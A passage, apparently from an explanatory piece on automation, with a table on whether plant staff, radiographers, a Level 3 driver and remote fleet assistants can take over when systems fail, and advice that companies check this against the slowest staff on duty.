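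| Braham's two employees | Yes, with stored water | Yes, inside the plant | Barely | Reserve staff |
| Radiographers without dose records | Sometimes | No | Usually | Offline copies of the records |
| A Level 3 driver who is reading when the car fails silently | Often not | Only after looking up | Yes | A car that detects the failure and stops safely |
| Remote assistants when a whole fleet needs help | No | Only if the connection works | No | Cars that can clear the road unaided |

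A company should conclude that its staff can take over only if this is true of the people who will be on duty, including the slowest of them and the night shift. An average recovery time of six hours doesn't help if the only person who can achieve it is on holiday. Staff may also lose the ability to take over when an operator retires, even if the automation hasn't changed. The company should therefore check again whenever staff leave or someone proposes removing a manual switch that seems unused.
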